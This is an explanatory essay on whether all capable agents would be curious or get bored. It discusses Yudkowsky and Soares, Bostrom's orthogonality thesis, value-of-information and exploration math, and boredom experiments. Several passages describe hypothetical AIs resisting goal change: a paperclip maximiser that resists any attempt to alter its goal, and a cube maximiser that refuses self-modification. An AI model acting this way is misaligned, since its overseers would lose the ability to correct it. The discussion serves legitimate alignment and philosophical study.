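# Would every rational agent be curious and get bored? The case against projecting human motives onto all agents

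## The inference from what is useful to what every agent wants

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, warns against "the temptation of universalizing anthropomorphic values." Yudkowsky accepted that any rational agent, whatever it wants, has to divide its efforts between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. (An agent, in this literature, is anything that picks actions to reach goals, such as a person, an animal, an imagined alien, or some computer programs.) But he denied that every rational agent must therefore have anything like human boredom, tiring of the old method now and then and going exploring.

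The essay belongs to a series he called Fun Theory, about what would make a very long future worth having. He tried to name the human qualities on which the value of that future most depends, though he called the attempt a fool's errand, and he listed sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thought that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value. By "boredom" he meant a standing preference for moderate novelty. People tire of playing one level of Super Mario Brothers, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time, but they don't want to tire of breathing or of obeying the same laws of physics every day. If this preference is peculiar to our species, a future run by minds without it could be enormously dull by our standards. If every rational agent has it anyway, nobody needs to worry about losing it.

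Later the same month, in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, an imagined objector insists that "at least boredom has to be a universal value", because it evolved in humans for its usefulness and minds without it will fail to thrive and die out. This argument differs slightly from the one about rationality because it relies on competition to remove agents that lack boredom, whether or not any of them works out that exploring is useful. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes another version, in which a very intelligent machine without curiosity would notice the lack and give itself a delight in discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares have often met such reasoning as an argument for building superintelligence (AI that far outstrips people at nearly every kind of thinking) without delay, on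 the grounds that a machine that loved novelty and learning as we do would surely make a good future.

### The four steps

Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

1. Every agent faces a certain problem.
2. Every capable agent therefore behaves in a certain way.
3. Every capable agent therefore has the motive that produces this behaviour in us.
4. Every capable agent therefore values the thing for its own sake.

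In the case of curiosity, the inference starts from the fact that no agent begins with all the knowledge relevant to its goals, so investigating is useful. Humans feel an urge to find things out and enjoy satisfying it. The final step is the claim that every capable agent would consider finding things out worthwhile even if nothing ever came of it.

Few people dispute step 1. Berger-Tal, Nathan and colleagues (2014), in *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma*, call the balance between gaining knowledge and using it "one of the most basic trade-offs in nature", and their mathematical model of it is meant to apply to humans, animals and organisations. In that model, the need to explore shrinks as the surroundings become more uniform, and in extremely predictable surroundings the little that a newcomer learns at the outset is enough. So "every agent" is a slight overstatement, but nobody's argument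 depends on it, and the disputes concern steps 2 to 4.

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a raccoon in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* helps to separate those steps. The raccoon is fiddling with a sealed container in the trash, which is behaviour anyone can see. A person watching will probably think it is curious and may feel some kinship with it, because a person fiddling in the same way would want to know what was inside and feel a small reward on finding out. People also approve of that reward. They treat knowledge as a good thing to pursue, while another mind might treat it as a "necessary but annoying cost" of getting what it wants. A mind could investigate without enjoying it, and could presumably enjoy investigating without treating knowledge as an ideal. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there is more than one way to get an agent to investigate. An agent could estimate how much better it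 would do by learning something before it acts, a quantity known as the value of information, and investigate whatever scored well.

The inference fails in some ordinary cases. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that filing a tax return serves the goals of many people in modern societies, yet we would not normally say that anyone has a "drive" to fill out the form. Steps 1 and 2 roughly hold here, since most people face the demand and most comply, but step 3 is false and step 4 is absurd. So the reasoning is invalid as it stands, though its conclusion about curiosity could still be true. People feel curiosity but no urge to file tax returns, and whatever explains that difference in us may hold for other agents too. A defender of the inference has to say what the explanation is.

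### Means, ends and utility

Something has instrumental value to an agent if the agent wants it because it helps to get something else, and final value, which Yudkowsky calls "terminal" value, if the agent wants it for its own sake. His earlier essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a trip to the supermarket for chocolate. You put your car keys in your pocket because you need them to drive there. If you then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, you take the keys out again, because you wanted them only to get the chocolate. A final value need not override everything else. Someone might want his sister to live for its own sake, but still let her die if saving her would destroy the Earth.

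The phrase "regardless of its utility function" appears in the reasoning that Yudkowsky warned against. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. In the same essay he works through a small case. The sister has pneumonia. That she lives scores 1 and that she dies scores 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the score of each outcome multiplied by its probability given that action, summed over all the outcomes:

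EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so an agent that maximises expected utility gives the drug. The utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself. The agent wants it only because of what it believes penicillin does, and if it came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would try just as hard to keep the drug away from her. An agent with no term for knowledge in its utility function might likewise gather knowledge persistently for as long as it expected the knowledge to be useful, and stop when it no longer did.

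The problem behind step 1 is called the exploration-exploitation tradeoff, the choice between using the best option known and testing others that may prove better. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, give the example of moving to a new city, trying a few restaurants and finding a favourite. Going back there guarantees a good dinner but may mean missing a better one, while constant experiment means giving up many good dinners. No single rule solves the problem in every environment. The simplest method they describe involves no motive: the agent usually takes the option it rates highest and occasionally, by chance, a lower one. A more refined method favours the options about which the agent is most uncertain. Two people can also make the same choice to explore when only one of them is bored. Suppose both try a new noodle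 bar. One is sick of her usual place. The other still likes his as much as ever, but he expects to live in the city for ten more years and thinks it is worth risking one dinner to find out whether the noodle bar is better.

### Intelligence and odd goals

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary agent that appears throughout this debate. An early statement of the idea, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), describes a superintelligence whose only goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom used it to illustrate the claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. In a public library, such an agent might well read for months, starting with steel and wire and moving on to the psychology of the people who own the steel. An observer might easily mistake it for a scholar, but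 it would read only as long as reading promised more paperclips than doing something else.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in the 2012 paper, addresses whether such a thing is possible. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, so that almost any level of intelligence can, at least in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. Similarly, you can't infer from an accountant's command of the tax code whether she works for a hospice or a smuggler. But the accountant still has human likes and dislikes, while the thesis also covers minds that share none of them.

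Bostrom hedges the thesis in several places. A very dim system might lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and he says outright that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The thesis also does not make intelligent agents unpredictable, because some means serve so many different ends that many agents would pursue them. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental values. He expects agents to value many kinds of information in this way, though an agent with reliable experts to consult might have little use for knowledge of its own. He therefore accepts much of step 2, but he rejects the assumption in step 4, since "scientific curiosity" comes first in his list of the final values that nobody should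 simply assume a superintelligence will share.

A single possible exception is enough to refute a claim about every rational agent. If a brilliant mind that cares only about paperclips is possible, step 4 is false, even if such minds are rare and nobody is likely to build one. There are two ways to resist this argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers "more or less" any goal, so someone could argue that indifference to knowledge is among the exceptions, along with the wish to be stupid. Or someone could reject the thesis altogether, on the ground that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs and those beliefs bring certain desires. David Hume's theory of motivation would block this second reply, since Hume held that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire already in place. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but claims not to need it. He suggests that an agent with a strong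 enough desire for paperclips could go on making them whatever else it came to believe.

### Two senses of "rational"

Some philosophers would say that the paperclip maximiser, however intelligent, is not rational, but they may be using the word in a different sense from Yudkowsky's. In one sense, an agent is rational if it is good at choosing means to its goals. In another, it must also respond to whatever reasons there are, including any reasons to have some goals and not others. Bostrom words his thesis in terms of intelligence to avoid this second, "normatively thicker" meaning.

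Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anybody, but when planning ahead he will always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Suppose he needs a tooth out. He compares dentists and books one who will operate without anaesthetic next Tuesday for a small discount. His planning is faultless, but Parfit held that the preference behind it is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent.

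The claim "any rational agent would want to avoid agony next Tuesday" is false if "rational" means good at achieving one's goals, because the man with the dental appointment is a counterexample. If "rational" means responsive to reasons, his existence doesn't show whether the claim is true. Perhaps everyone has a reason to care about future Tuesdays and he fails to see it, or perhaps there is no such reason, and we can't tell which by observing how well he plans. The same goes for "any rational agent would want to understand the world for its own sake". A superb planner that learned only what it could use would refute this claim in the first sense of "rational" but leave it open in the second, because understanding might be worth having whether or not the planner noticed.

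It is a mistake to argue for a claim about every rational agent in one sense of "rational" and then rely on it in the other. A good argument that everyone has reason to value knowledge would show that the incurious planner is missing something, but not that the planner will change or that nobody could build one. That would follow only if intelligence by itself led an agent to recognize such reasons, and recognizing them produced the desire. Bostrom concentrates on the thinner notion because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that falls short of full rationality could still be very powerful. Yudkowsky's warning uses the thin notion too, and "rational agent" has that meaning below except where the argument is about reasons.

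Three opposing views each defend part of the inference. Tim Tyler, in a comment under *In Praise of Boredom*, called boredom "a universal instrumental value" and said that efficient agents will show it whenever they have a large and mostly unexplored space to search. A second view follows Immanuel Kant in holding that reason itself is a source of ends. On this view, according to a summary of David Chalmers's *The Singularity*, more rational machines will have better values. Finally, philosophers who draw on Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson argue that we can recognise something as an agent only if we can see much of what it wants as worth wanting, so a creature with wholly alien ends would not be an agent.

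## The case that curiosity and boredom are human ends

The argument that all three views oppose starts with natural selection. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky writes that humans acquired boredom the same way as their other emotions, when "evolution's instrumental policies became our own terminal values". His example is that sex is fun even if you use birth control. Ancestors who enjoyed sex left more descendants, and they passed on the enjoyment without a wish for descendants attached. So a couple using contraception are reaching one of their own goals, enjoyment, rather than misunderstanding how to reach a deeper one.

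In an older essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that biologists have begun to understand the full range of causes of reproductive success only in the last century, arguably only in the last fifty years. A creature that set out to spread its genes without that knowledge would do badly, however intelligent it was. So selection gave animals cruder rewards instead of a wish to spread their genes. A liking for fatty food is one of these rewards, and a liking for novelty would be another. Presumably our ancestors did better when they tired of a familiar berry patch and looked elsewhere. We inherited that tendency, and it persists in people who no longer forage.

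Human boredom is also peculiar, in Yudkowsky's account, because two kinds of repetition are exempt from it. One is low-level processes such as breathing and cell division, which nobody can avoid repeating and on which everything interesting depends. The other is thinking, which is so general that someone who does nothing else can still do an immense number of different things. He imagines a person discovering the true laws of physics who suddenly gets bored with changing her beliefs in the light of observation, and decides to believe whatever she reads on the message board 4chan. He also imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it can see its own code, and sees the same position evaluator and sorting routine run at every move. He thinks we should want novelty at the level in between, which includes games and dinners. By novelty he means, roughly, something learnable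 that earlier insights don't already cover.

Yudkowsky writes "should" here, and says that our actual circuitry probably doesn't work like this. He expects it to respond to cruder cues, such as predictability and effort. So the value he calls human is partly an idealized version of what humans have. One reader commented that it looked like "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept", since plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for the status. Another replied by asking whether these people watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. The first reader's comment is a weak objection to Yudkowsky's main point, because if even some humans lack the preference, it is unlikely to be universal among rational agents. It is a stronger objection to his claim that a future without the preference would be worth very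 little.

### An agent that never tires

A paperclip maximiser also has to explore. Yudkowsky expects it to put some of its resources into looking for better ways to make paperclips or harvest raw material from stars, and the rest into the harvesting and, perhaps after a very long delay, the manufacture. It would use the best method found so far, over and over. Early on, it would search a great deal, because it could use any improvement for all the time that remains. Later, the search would turn up less and less, so the agent would think less and make more paperclips. It would never get sick of a method, and would drop one only when it had found a better one.

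Humans, by contrast, seek what Yudkowsky describes as a steady trickle of novelty. His main reason for thinking that we want this for its own sake is that it "is not the most efficient instrumental method for exploring and exploiting". Someone who explored purely for the results would do most of it at the start and then stop. He wonders whether people become more tolerant of repetition as they age, since someone who discovers something at seventy has less time to use it. If so, some of our boredom follows the same calculation as the paperclip maximiser's searching, and the human end is harder to separate from the efficient method than he suggests. Tyler objected that the maximiser settles into repetition only because, in the example, it runs out of things to find.

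Yudkowsky's essay imagines aliens whose taste for novelty differs from ours in other ways. A species with no taste for novelty might play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, again and again, while machines without feelings do the tedious work of searching for a more exciting one. A second species gets bored but has a narrower idea of what counts as the same thing, so a slightly different shade of pixel is enough to relieve its boredom. By our standards, nearly all of its civilisation would be repetition. Yudkowsky also considers aliens who are more easily bored than we are. They might look at one day in the life of one human being and see no reason to bother with the rest of us. We would find them chaotic, since they would never play one game long enough to get good at it.

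The claim that every rational agent gets bored is less definite than it sounds, because an agent has to sort experiences into old and new before it can tire of the old ones, and there are many ways to sort them. The need to explore constrains the sorting a little, since an agent that treated every change of shade as a discovery would waste its time. But agents with different goals need to notice different things. For example, a wine merchant and a glass recycler could reasonably disagree about whether two bottles are the same.

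### Behaviour, drive and delight

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, made a shorter version of the argument in 2023 in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He complains that economists, longevity researchers and general technologists keep conflating three things called "curiosity". The first is a set of behaviours that help in understanding the world: noticing surprise and confusion, and attending to them until they are explained. The second is the drive that evolved in humans to produce those behaviours. The third is curiosity as something fun that people value for its own sake. Soares thinks an AI will probably need the behaviours to do anything difficult. He argues that this doesn't imply the AI will care about curiosity as we do, and he suspects it won't.

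Even in people, seeking information as a means to something else, feeling driven to seek it, and delighting in seeking it can occur separately. A plumber traces a leak through two ceilings because the customer is paying, and would be happy to find it sooner. Someone who lies awake at two in the morning reading about plane crashes and wishes he could stop has the drive, but he doesn't value what it makes him do. A retired teacher who does the crossword every day, and would do it even if it had no further benefit, has the delight.

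Soares is making a limited point about logic. He allows that an AI might have something like a human drive or emotion, but it might not connect to the rest of the AI's motivation the way emotions do in humans.

In a long comment under Soares's post, one reader discusses why animals need such drives. Kittens pounce clumsily on pretend prey because nobody can copy a trained adult cat's brain into a kitten, so each one has to learn to hunt from scratch. A company that made robot cats could copy one trained network into every new body. Each robot would then need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its own legs, so it would have no need to play. The commenter thinks that curiosity, likewise, is useful only if the surroundings are unpredictable, though not hopelessly so, and the animal lives long enough and remembers well enough to benefit from what it learns.

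The same comment describes a population that explores even though none of its members is curious. In its example, a large fleet of robots pools its experience. Each robot gets one hypothesis about how the world works and acts on it without wavering until it succeeds or is wrecked. The shared model then learns from the results and sends out the next batch. A single robot would look like a closed-minded fanatic, but the commenter says this is an optimal way for a population to divide its efforts between exploring and exploiting. The commenter reports no trial of such a fleet, but the sketch suggests that a group could show the exploratory behaviour Soares attributes to any effective mind even if none of its members did.

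### Delight in discovery, or no interest at all

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people find it natural to infer that every rational agent would be curious because they see only two options, an emotional delight in finding things out and a complete lack of interest in learning. They accept that if those were the only two, a very intelligent machine would do well to give itself the delight. But they call this a false dilemma, because an agent can also decide what to learn by the value of the information.

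The textbook formula for that value is:

VOI = Σ P(answer) × EU(best action given that answer) − EU(best action without the answer)

Suppose an agent passes a discoloured patch of ground, and one such patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 units to it. If it knew the treasure was there, it would collect 1,000 units, and if it knew there was none, it would walk on and collect nothing. Without looking, it would also walk on and collect nothing, so the value of finding out is 0.002 × 1,000 + 0.998 × 0 − 0 = 2 units. The agent digs if digging uses up less than 2 units, and otherwise it keeps walking.

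Yudkowsky and Soares chose the buried treasure example, though not the numbers used here, as a hard case for their view. A person who pokes at an odd patch of earth usually has no estimate in mind. She just wants to know, and she sometimes finds something that no calculation would have led her to look for. They reply that evolution built her sense of which oddities are worth investigating from a long record of what proved useful. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes us very curious and a discoloured patch of earth slightly curious, while nobody wakes up and wonders whether their hand is still attached to their wrist. Another kind of mind could study the same record, learn that some information turns out to be useful for unforeseeable reasons, and set aside time to look for it. It might always investigate mysterious squawking, but investigate patches of earth only when doing so took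 little effort.

They add that human curiosity isn't especially well tuned. People were long satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning, and students today are often bored by the mathematics of how lightning works, which has far more practical value. Our sense of wonder is much older than science and has had no time to adjust to it. An agent that revised its policy as it saw what worked could do better. This gives a capable agent some reason to prefer the calculation, whereas Soares's distinction showed only that there are other options. But the argument depends on the agent being good at such estimates. For a creature with little time or memory, a rough urge to investigate strange things might work better than a careful calculation that it performs badly.

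Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about boredom. They imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. They chose cheesecake because no one can calculate the best recipe in advance, so the agent has to experiment. It might spend its first million years, and one entire galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating the same one twice. Once further improvements had become negligible, it would switch all at once to the best recipe it had found, turn the remaining galaxies into that cheesecake, and eat it until the end of time.

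The search uses about a billionth of the agent's resources, so it is worth doing if the final recipe is better than the first decent one by more than about one part in a billion. The same plan can therefore include a vast amount of exploration and almost no variety afterward. During that first million years, an observer would have called the agent a tireless experimenter. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer the worry that such a mind would stagnate technologically. They argue that it would have investigated every technology with the slightest chance of helping before it settled down.

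They also state the example's three assumptions. The agent's preferences depend only on the number of cheesecakes and how tasty they are, a recipe's tastiness doesn't change once the agent has learned it, and there is no penalty for repetition. If tastiness did change, the agent would have reason to keep sampling recipes. The third assumption is the point in dispute, so the example can't prove that a mind would lack boredom, but it does show that a mind without boredom would not be making a mistake. The cheesecake eater would know that a human would find its life dull, but this would give it no reason to change.

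### The pill

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a mind would not take up curiosity just because someone pointed out how good it feels. Their example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It considers rebuilding itself to pursue happiness. It simulates its future self and correctly predicts that this self would be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that this self would spend some of its resources on happiness, leaving fewer cubes. The AI judges the plan by the number of cubes, so it turns the plan down.

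To make the refusal seem less strange, they reverse the offer. An alien offers you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would plead with people not to change you back, but hardly anyone would see that as a reason to take it. For the cube maximiser, a pill for curiosity would be like a drug that made you feel delighted whenever you opened a car door. You already open car doors when you need to get in, so the drug wouldn't help you buy groceries, and you might stand in the car park opening and closing the door instead. Even an AI that cared about feeling good would have no obvious reason to make the feeling depend on novelty when it could set its pleasure to the maximum and leave it there.

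This is a good argument about whether an agent would adopt a motive, provided the agent judges the change by its present goals and already does the useful part of the work well. Yudkowsky and Soares state the second condition when they ask why an AI that is "already accounting for the non-obvious value of information" would want to edit itself. Without that condition, the answer could change. A cube maximiser that was bad at estimating what was worth learning might take the pill because it calculated that a love of discovery would bring it more cubes in the end, even after subtracting the time lost to puzzles.

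The argument doesn't show that an agent would lack curiosity to begin with, and it applies equally well to an agent that starts out curious. Suppose that a machine loves discovery for its own sake from its first day, and somebody offers it a pill that would replace that love with an efficient calculation. The machine predicts that its future self would do less discovering for the sake of discovery, so it refuses, by the same reasoning that keeps the cube maximiser from becoming curious. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly conclude that a mind wouldn't adopt a preference for novelty or a disdain for boredom if it "didn't start with them".

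Yet they also write that an AI that starts out with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more effective calculation. A footnote limits this claim to AIs that don't prefer pursuing information in an emotional way, so it doesn't conflict with the pill argument. An AI that had the urge but didn't value it, like the man reading about plane crashes, would welcome the replacement, while the retired teacher would decline it. Whether an agent would keep its curiosity therefore depends largely on which motives it starts with and whether it values them, and the pill argument leaves both questions open.

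Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some AIs may not coldly calculate the value of information. They say large language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values "just like humans did". An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, and AIs in general may have messy goals that pull in different directions. They think a superintelligence will most likely use passionless calculation to do what curiosity does for humans. They are more confident that AIs won't care about the specifically human kind of curiosity, which they call a "significantly easier call".

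They consider this the easier call because there are countless ways to motivate a mind to look into surprises, so it would be a coincidence for a machine to end up with ours. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about how the possibilities are distributed, and nobody has counted them. A commenter under Soares's post argued instead that powerful minds will have curiosity drives by default. The commenter agreed that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, "but how do you get there?" A drive to explore helps a learner improve while it is still too weak to plan. If that is right, the machine would have the drive before it was clever enough to consider any pills, although it still might not be our drive, or one that the machine valued.

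### Would a future without boredom be worthless?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes a claim about what would be good, which is separate from what agents would want. He imagines a mind that has all of human value except boredom. It spends the rest of time, as far as its influence can reach, "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". He considers such a future close to worthless and takes it as evidence that value is fragile, meaning that losing a single component can destroy nearly all of it.

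You could accept the whole argument about paperclips, cheesecake and pills and still think it would be good for a mind to replay one experience a trillion times. If each run is worth 1 and the values add up, the total is a trillion, and this may be the best future anyone could produce. If repetitions add nothing, the total is 1. Yudkowsky needs something close to the second rule, which is a premise about value, so no fact about how agents explore can establish it.

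*Against Against Boredom* tries to supply such a premise. It replies to an essay that looked forward to a time when technology has done nearly all it can to improve human life, and people might remove their own capacity for boredom to become happier still. The reply uses a toy moral theory, which its author does not fully hold, to explain why that would be objectionable. Its need for a moral theory illustrates the gap. Yudkowsky mostly relies on readers' reactions to the example, and those reactions differ. One commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium", a slang word for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

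Yudkowsky also considers an objection from an imaginary cosmopolitan. The future might look dull by provincial human standards, the cosmopolitan says, but a galaxy full of agents who are nothing like us could still find great value in their own goals, and it would be bigoted to insist on ours. Yudkowsky has no problem with a civilisation of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and whose life stories he could never understand. He says that is what the future looks like if things go right, but he denies that it would come about by default. A paperclip maximiser doesn't want a rich and mysterious universe, and nobody will make one unless someone with power wants it.

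Yudkowsky then replies that a person who pictures alien societies and approves of them is almost certainly picturing beings who are conscious, enjoy themselves and don't have the same experience for ever. Those conditions are values too, and the human brain is the only place we know of that specifies them. The cosmopolitan has removed only "a surface veneer" of obviously human goals. This is a strong reply to someone who has been imagining a lively galaxy, but it doesn't answer the commenter who is content with orgasmium, because that commenter has pictured the repetition accurately and doesn't mind it.

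In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith observes that a decent number of people endorse value systems that are fine with repeating the best experience over and over. They include various friends of his, though he admits that he moves in strange circles. By Yudkowsky's standard, these people's ethics would destroy nearly all value if they shaped the future, which would make these people paperclip maximisers relative to Yudkowsky. Humans are on both sides of the quarrel over boredom, so it doesn't divide humans from alien machines.

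The natural defence is that people would agree if they reflected long enough. Perhaps the friends would see the point of boredom, or Yudkowsky would stop insisting on it. Carlsmith calls this claim "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People share bodies, genes and ways of thinking that an AI would not, and this may be enough to make them agree, but somebody would have to show that it is.

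Carlsmith also examines the best general argument he has seen for fragility, called extremal Goodhart after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Richer dinners tend to taste better, but the richest possible dinner is a block of butter, which doesn't taste good. Similarly, two sets of values that agree about everyday cases may diverge when a very powerful agent searches a vast space for whatever scores highest on one of them. If the connection breaks down completely, the winning outcome will be no better by the other set of values than one picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive, because it would have to say much more about when the connection breaks. He also notes, following Katja Grace, that deleting boredom or consciousness is a rather specific way for values to be "slightly" different. And if the argument does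 work, it has no obvious stopping point, since two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, and he suspects that much of the horror comes from picturing any single agent as dictator of the universe, optimising as hard as it can. Someone who holds that boredom is essential could agree with him, but would then have to explain why losing boredom, the example in *Value is Fragile*, is so much worse than the disagreements people already live with.

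In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He paraphrases their reasoning as saying that you can infer little about what a mind will later want from its selection and training, and that joyful or valuable states of mind are so rare that they are unlikely to result. He thinks this proves too much, because it would also condemn any descendants of ours who change through selection or culture. Some people have told him that the difference is how fast AI might change. He answers that culture changes values quickly too, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than the rate at which the creatures involved experience events.

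Hanson also thinks joy is likely to be common. If he is right, a future without human boredom might still contain an enormous amount of happiness, though perhaps the same happiness many times over. How good that would be depends again on how we add up the value of repeated experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares would also dispute that such a future would be happy. They point to Stockfish, a program that plays better chess than any human without being happy or sad about it, as a sign that minds can work very well without pleasure.

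## The case that every capable agent will be curious and get bored

Tim Tyler argues that practically any goal-directed system will acquire boredom as an instrumental value, because getting stuck on one activity is a common fault that keeps agents from reaching their goals. By boredom he means mainly a tendency to stop sampling the same region of a search space, the set of options that an agent could try. His argument doesn't depend on feelings, so a chess program that is never happy or sad is not a counterexample. Suppose a prospector has a hundred hillsides to test and money for thirty holes. If she drills all thirty on the first hillside, she will know it very well but learn nothing about the other ninety-nine. She would do better to move on, whether she is looking for gold, water or fossils.

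Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, describe a rule from computer science, the upper confidence bound, that makes an agent behave in roughly this way. The agent takes the average payoff of each option so far, adds a bonus, and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus for option i is:

bonus = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the total number of choices the agent has made, and nᵢ is the number of times it has picked option i. After 100 choices, an option picked 90 times gets a bonus of 0.32, and one picked 10 times gets 0.96. So the agent switches to the neglected option unless the favourite's average reward is at least 0.64 higher. The favourite becomes relatively less attractive just because the agent has picked it so often. The agent doesn't need a dislike of repetition among its goals, because the bonus reflects the chance that a rarely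 tried option will turn out to be better.

Tyler expects agents to get bored with some things but not others. He imagines a gold-mining agent that never tires of digging holes but gets bored with scientific research that brings in no gold. He expects this kind of boredom, like a desire for atoms, energy and space, to arise in a wide class of machines that simply maximise utility. So he sees no need to figure out how human boredom works and program it in.

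One reader objected that the best strategy is sometimes to keep doing the same thing. A professional poker player on a year-long losing streak should keep playing the best known strategy, however tedious and discouraging that is. This is a good objection to the claim that capable agents will simply dislike repetition. Tyler could answer that an efficient agent would know that a run of bad cards is weak evidence against its strategy, and would keep playing. But then capable agents would all share good judgement about when to move on, which is quite different from what people usually mean by boredom.

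### Pure boredom and the human kind

Yudkowsky thought he had already answered Tyler's argument. He accused Tyler of trolling, asked other readers to vote the comment down, and wrote that "the math of exploration-exploitation does not give you anything like humanlike boredom." Tyler replied that the math gives "pure boredom", the kind an agent has when it searches a space efficiently. He said human boredom only approximates this because humans are imperfect and have limited resources.

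Despite their tone, Yudkowsky and Tyler agree on a good deal. Both expect a paperclip maximiser to search widely while there is much to find, and Tyler accepts that it will repeat itself once the search is exhausted, though a real search might never reach that point. They disagree about what a future with only the pure kind of boredom would be worth. In July 2011 Tyler added a note to his original comment about a recording in which Yudkowsky discussed roughly this point. According to Tyler, Yudkowsky said that there is a convergent solution to the exploration-exploitation tradeoff, and that it leads to "what we would regard as a boring, worthless, valueless future". Tyler complained that Yudkowsky gave hardly any argument for this.

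The complaint was partly fair. Yudkowsky made one claim about how an efficient agent behaves and another about how good the result would be. The cheesecake example, which he and Soares published fourteen years later, provides an argument for the first claim, at least for an agent with preferences as simple as the example assumes. The second claim still depends on readers' reactions.

Tyler's own remarks about value were no better supported. He said that our civilisation maximises entropy, and that this hardly seems more interesting than maximising paperclips. Another reader replied that this was like saying cows act to maximise the methane in the atmosphere. Entropy is a side effect of what people do, so we can't judge from it whether the things they aim at are worth having.

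His more promising argument was that much of human boredom is already instrumental. People tire quickly of some tasks and hardly at all of others, and the same person's boredom varies with the situation. He pointed out that evolution couldn't easily have wired in a single rate of boredom for everything. If our boredom mostly follows the value of exploring, a civilisation with only the efficient kind of boredom might resemble ours more than Yudkowsky fears. Psychologists have looked for a connection between boredom and the value of exploring.

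### Bored students

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* that boredom is a signal that helps people manage the exploration-exploitation tradeoff, and ran three experiments on Princeton students. In the first, 25 students spent about an hour guessing computer-generated numbers between 0 and 100, earning more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so the students could learn to guess better. In others the numbers were random, so there was nothing to learn. In the rest, the screen showed each number before the student guessed it, which made a perfect score easy. Every few turns the students rated how bored they were.

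The students were most bored when the screen showed them the answer and least bored when they could learn, with the random games in between. Across all the games, boredom was lower where the students' errors were changing faster. These changes accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in average ratings. Time accounted for some of the rest, since boredom rose during the session in all three kinds of game.

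In the second experiment, 20 students could quit a game at any time and start another, which was equally likely to be any of the three kinds. Good guesses earned them a bonus of up to $7. They stayed longest in the games where they could learn. They left the games with visible answers sooner, although those games offered the most points. Nobody played any game for its full hundred turns. The students didn't rate their boredom this time, so the link between boredom and quitting relies on the ratings from the first experiment. The reported sample size is also inconsistent with one of the statistical tests, which compares each student's behaviour in two kinds of game and has 23 degrees of freedom, which implies 24 students instead of 20.

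An agent that understood the rules and wanted to maximise its points would have stayed in a game with visible answers until the end, but the students gave up points to leave. Geana and colleagues suggest that sampling more games may have helped the students recognise the random ones sooner. They also suggest that people may have a general bias towards exploring, acquired through evolution or development because exploring is usually worthwhile when there is so much to find out. This second explanation supports Tyler's view, because it makes boredom an approximation to good searching. But it also supports Yudkowsky's, because a bias that persists even when it loses people points no longer tracks the value of exploring in that situation.

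The third experiment separates the two more clearly. Forty students played 72 short games, choosing between two imaginary slot machines, one of which they knew better than the other. All played the same games, but Geana and colleagues had told them in advance to expect different tasks afterwards. Ten expected to watch an entertaining YouTube video, ten expected to count the words in a two-page article on mathematical typography, and the rest expected something in between. The students who expected the video rated the slot machines as more boring than those who expected the word count did.

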